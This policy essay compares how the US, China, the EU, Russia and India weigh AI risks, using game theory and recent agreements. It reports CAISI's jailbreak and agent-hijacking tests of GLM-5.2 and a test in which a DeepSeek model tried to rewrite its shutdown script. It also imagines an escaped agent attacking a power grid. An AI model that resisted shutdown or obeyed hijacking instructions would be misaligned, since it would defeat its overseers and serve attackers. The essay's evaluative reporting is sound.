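In the assurance game, A thinks the drones are so unreliable that it would rather neither state had them than be the only one that did. It deploys only if it expects B to. Let q be the probability that B holds back. A's expected payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q) if it holds back and 3q + 2(1 − q) if it deploys, so it should hold back if q is above one half. Good evidence that B will hold back is therefore enough to keep A from deploying, without any penalty. But if being the only state without drones meant losing a war, and A valued that outcome at −3 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 83 per cent sure that B would hold back.

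Mistaking a frightened state for an indifferent one can therefore do harm. If B wrongly concludes that A will deploy regardless, B deploys too, and A, which would have waited, no longer has a reason to. An indifferent state fits neither table, because it likes both states deploying at least as much as both holding back, so inspectors and reassurance would give it no reason to hold back.

### China's rules at home

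The Chinese government is strict about the risks it fears most. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. The rules do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, such as those that only do research or sell only abroad.

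Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November, contains more detailed requirements. Such requirements can be precise. Under an earlier technical document, from 2024, a chatbot had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not comply by refusing to discuss politics. Companies were also told to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but the document set no pass mark for these. The standard's American translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

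Chinese institutions have since paid more attention to such dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments similar to those international developers had made in Seoul that May, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publish voluntary guidance, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (now in version 2.0), which lists "red lines" that no model should cross. This framework is separate from the one for open-weight models that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

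President Xi Jinping backed both open source and controllable AI in a speech in July 2026. These aims conflict when a model is dangerous, because nobody can control copies of its weights after they are published. Beijing's draft export controls from October suggest that officials have noticed the conflict, although they may care more about keeping valuable technology than about preventing misuse.

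China's domestic policy therefore shows concern about AI's risks, but China has shown less concern about harm abroad. An operator in Shanghai can lose its business if its chatbot criticises the Communist Party, while Chinese rules offer little help to a pensioner in Ohio defrauded by someone using a downloaded Chinese model. This is consistent with a government that ranks risks differently and puts its own stability first.

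### Mixed findings on GLM-5.2

Tests of Chinese models give some idea of how much their developers care about misuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious hacking requests much more readily than ones that stated no criminal purpose. It also resisted jailbreaks fairly well. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective, and the model still refused most of the malicious requests. When a jailbreak did get an answer, it often contained less useful detail than answers given without one.

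GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. It did better against "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it works for the attacker. None of 31 published hijacking attacks succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones.

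Z.ai clearly did some safety work. But the model's resistance to hijacking is weak evidence of concern for outsiders, because it mainly protects Z.ai's own customers, who might otherwise stop using the product. The model did worse at refusing questions about dangerous biology, and those refusals protect people who will never be Z.ai's customers.

The comparison with American models is not quite fair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their companies' filters on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its hosted service. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between hosted and open-weight models rather than from how much each developer cares about risk. For someone who downloads the weights, however, CAISI's test is realistic, and if anything too favourable to GLM-5.2, because CAISI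 left the model's trained refusals in place and a determined user can remove them.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The fullest account of it is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, it will place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

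| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | An analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, the ethics committee's approval, and consideration of a staged release |
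| L3 | At or above the leading models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek approves the publication of a model's weights separately from its release on the company's website and paid API, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to publish. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek must also test a model without the hosted service's safeguards before publishing its weights, because people who download them will not have those safeguards.

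In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model without the provider's filters tried 40 per cent of the time to rewrite the script that would shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). With the filters, the rate was 12 per cent. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation, which came out on 25 November, so it probably cared about more than appearances.

Much of DeepSeek's policy depends on trust. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a margin was wide enough or whether DeepSeek compared the right models. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product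 and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep promises they wrote themselves when those promises conflict with profit.

Outsiders can check some of DeepSeek's release policy. DeepSeek has promised to publish a summary of test results with each model, along with its reasons for the release. Another laboratory could download the weights and repeat the tests, but by then DeepSeek could not recall the weights. If DeepSeek withholds a model, the public may never learn that it existed, so the policy's successes would be harder to see than its failures.

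DeepSeek also says that its licences and terms of use cover the dangers it has identified. But it releases most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, so this safeguard will have little legal force unless it changes the licence.

Another weakness of the tiers is that the L1 ceiling rises whenever another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish anything below it after an ordinary assessment. If Moonshot released a model that was much better at hacking, DeepSeek could soon follow with one almost as good. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which might catch a slow build-up of danger. Still, it has mainly limited how far it will go ahead of other open developers, and has left itself free to keep up with them. A company that took the risks seriously but feared losing ground would probably write a rule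 like this.

DeepSeek may have had other reasons too, such as preparing to satisfy European regulators or responding to pressure from Beijing. Its four areas closely match the four systemic risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek may also have worked on the subject before publishing anything about it. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for severe risks. Experts told it that Chinese companies keep such work private to avoid damaging confidence in their products, while American companies publish theirs partly to help raise money.

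### American policy since 2025

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, describes a race for global dominance. It tells agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies. A country that buys such a package is less likely to buy from China, and the American supplier keeps some influence over how that country uses the technology.

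The same plan suggests that the government does see danger in AI. It called for research into how models work and how to control them. Under the plan, CAISI would test leading models for threats to national security, and federally funded laboratories could buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

Since then the Trump administration has moved further towards oversight, mostly without new laws. On 29 September 2026 it and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work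 before anyone has decided what they should check. If a company misses the deadline, the main consequence is likely to be the president's displeasure, and the dispute with Anthropic suggests that this can be serious.

The administration has openly ranked the risks in its military policy. Hegseth justified the "any lawful use" clause by saying that delay was riskier than imperfect alignment. That judgement weighs two dangers and may be wrong, but it is not indifference. A player in either game would give almost exactly the same reason if it expected its rival to deploy.

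### What each side says about the other

American critics accuse China of putting speed ahead of security, as CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* did in early 2025. By then, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices, mainly because of how the company handled data. By June 2026, critics were also objecting to the models themselves. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight systems, and calls them a serious and growing threat to American security.

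In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023, China opposed the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back other countries' AI. Chinese officials have American chip controls in mind. To Beijing, a government that blocks its rival's chips, uses AI in a war and resists binding rules looks more worried about losing its lead than about AI itself.

Each complaint has some basis. Chinese developers publish capable models with weaker safeguards than those on American hosted models, and the United States helped to block a binding text on autonomous weapons. But each side treats its own deployment as a response to the other's. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve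 humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could similarly defend open weights and domestic chips as protection against an American supplier that can cut off access.

### Europe, Russia and India

The European Union has the strictest general law on AI, so it is the hardest to call unconcerned. Yet it too ranks risks, banning emotion recognition in offices but leaving military and intelligence uses to its member states. It also fears falling behind. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment, and the EU has since postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems. It did so because European leaders had become more worried about the cost of the rules, though the harm those duties were meant to prevent was no less likely.

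Russia has few binding limits on AI and helped remove the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the Geneva text on autonomous weapons, but it does not dismiss the risks in its own documents. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it accepted that humans should control such weapons but argued that each state should decide how. It also argued that automated weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's fatigue or state of mind. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world and that nobody should have a monopoly on it.

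Those statements would fit a state that ranks risks differently or fears its rivals, but Russia has done little to support them. A state can easily promise human control if it alone decides what control means. Russia is also fighting a war in which autonomy helps drones keep working despite jamming, so it has a strong reason to reject limits whatever it thinks of the danger. Of the blocs discussed here, Russia gives outsiders the least evidence that it is not indifferent, at least in military matters.

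India shows that a government can set few binding limits on AI and explain why. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and their principles include safety and accountability as well as "innovation over restraint". In a country with few doctors in its villages, a medical chatbot that is sometimes wrong may be better than no advice, while a regulator in Denmark would compare the same chatbot with a nearby clinic. The two governments could therefore make different rules even if they agreed completely about how often the chatbot errs.

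### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI at three meetings between their leaders in 2026. Neither government's official summary of Trump's May visit to Beijing explicitly mentioned the technology rivalry, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the visit had started useful work on institutions to deal with the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities.

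In September Xi spent three days in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups. An incident channel is modest but useful. If an AI agent escaped a Chinese company's control and attacked an American power grid, officials in Beijing could quickly say that they had not ordered the attack.

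The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers much more than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it depends heavily on what counts as "major". A general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets during it, and a human would still have launched the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

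Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. But at the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect that day. Two days later, the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate for a binding treaty.

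The talks suggest that neither side is indifferent, because leaders who saw no danger would not need a channel for incidents. They are much weaker evidence of restraint, since neither government has given up a system it wanted or let the other inspect anything. The leaders have exchanged promises, which help in an assurance game if each side believes them but achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

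### Public opinion across countries

People in China are much more optimistic about AI than people in the United States. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, which may have raised the figure. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes.

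In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of people in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The survey did not include China. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

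Someone who expects great benefits from AI may still take its dangers seriously and want strict rules. Public worry also does not reliably lead to regulation. South Korea, whose people were among the least worried, has had a comprehensive AI law since January 2026. In the United States, where people were among the most worried, federal policy still relies largely on voluntary commitments and executive orders. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of why governments act as they do, especially on uses such as surveillance and targeting, which the Ipsos and Pew questions did not cover.

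### Conduct that would tell the explanations apart

Official statements cannot reveal a state's motives reliably, because an indifferent government can easily claim to be worried. How a state responds when circumstances change would be better evidence.

| What happens | A state that does not care | A state that ranks risks differently | A state that fears falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival demonstrably gives up a use | Carries on | Carries on if it never thought the use harmful | Stops in an assurance game, but carries on in a prisoner's dilemma |
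| New evidence shows that the use is dangerous | Carries on | Restricts the use if the danger is one it ranks highly | Looks for an agreement, but may carry on meanwhile |
| Others offer inspections that bind both sides | Refuses, or demands payment | Accepts for the risks it ranks highly | Accepts if the inspections are reliable |

Two AI companies have recently shown restraint, which gives their rivals a chance to respond. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. If Chinese developers slowed their own riskiest work in return, fear of falling behind would be a good explanation for their earlier speed. If they sped up, it would be hard to tell whether they were indifferent to the risks or wanted the lead. A two-month delay may also be too short for anyone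 to react to, particularly if outsiders cannot confirm it.

The incident channel could provide better evidence. A government that reported an accident at one of its own laboratories before the other side found out would accept embarrassment for the sake of safety. If both governments used the channel only to complain about each other, it would provide very little evidence.

A useful sign of concern from China would be a rule that protected foreigners even though it disadvantaged Chinese companies, such as a ban on publishing weights that make hacking much easier, even where the likely victims are abroad. For the United States, it would be a limit on its own armed forces that it kept even though China was not bound by it. Russia could let outsiders examine how its commanders control an autonomous weapon. If a DeepSeek model reached the highest tier in hacking, and the company kept the weights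 private while a competitor published those of a similar model, it would be hard to argue that DeepSeek's policy was only for show.
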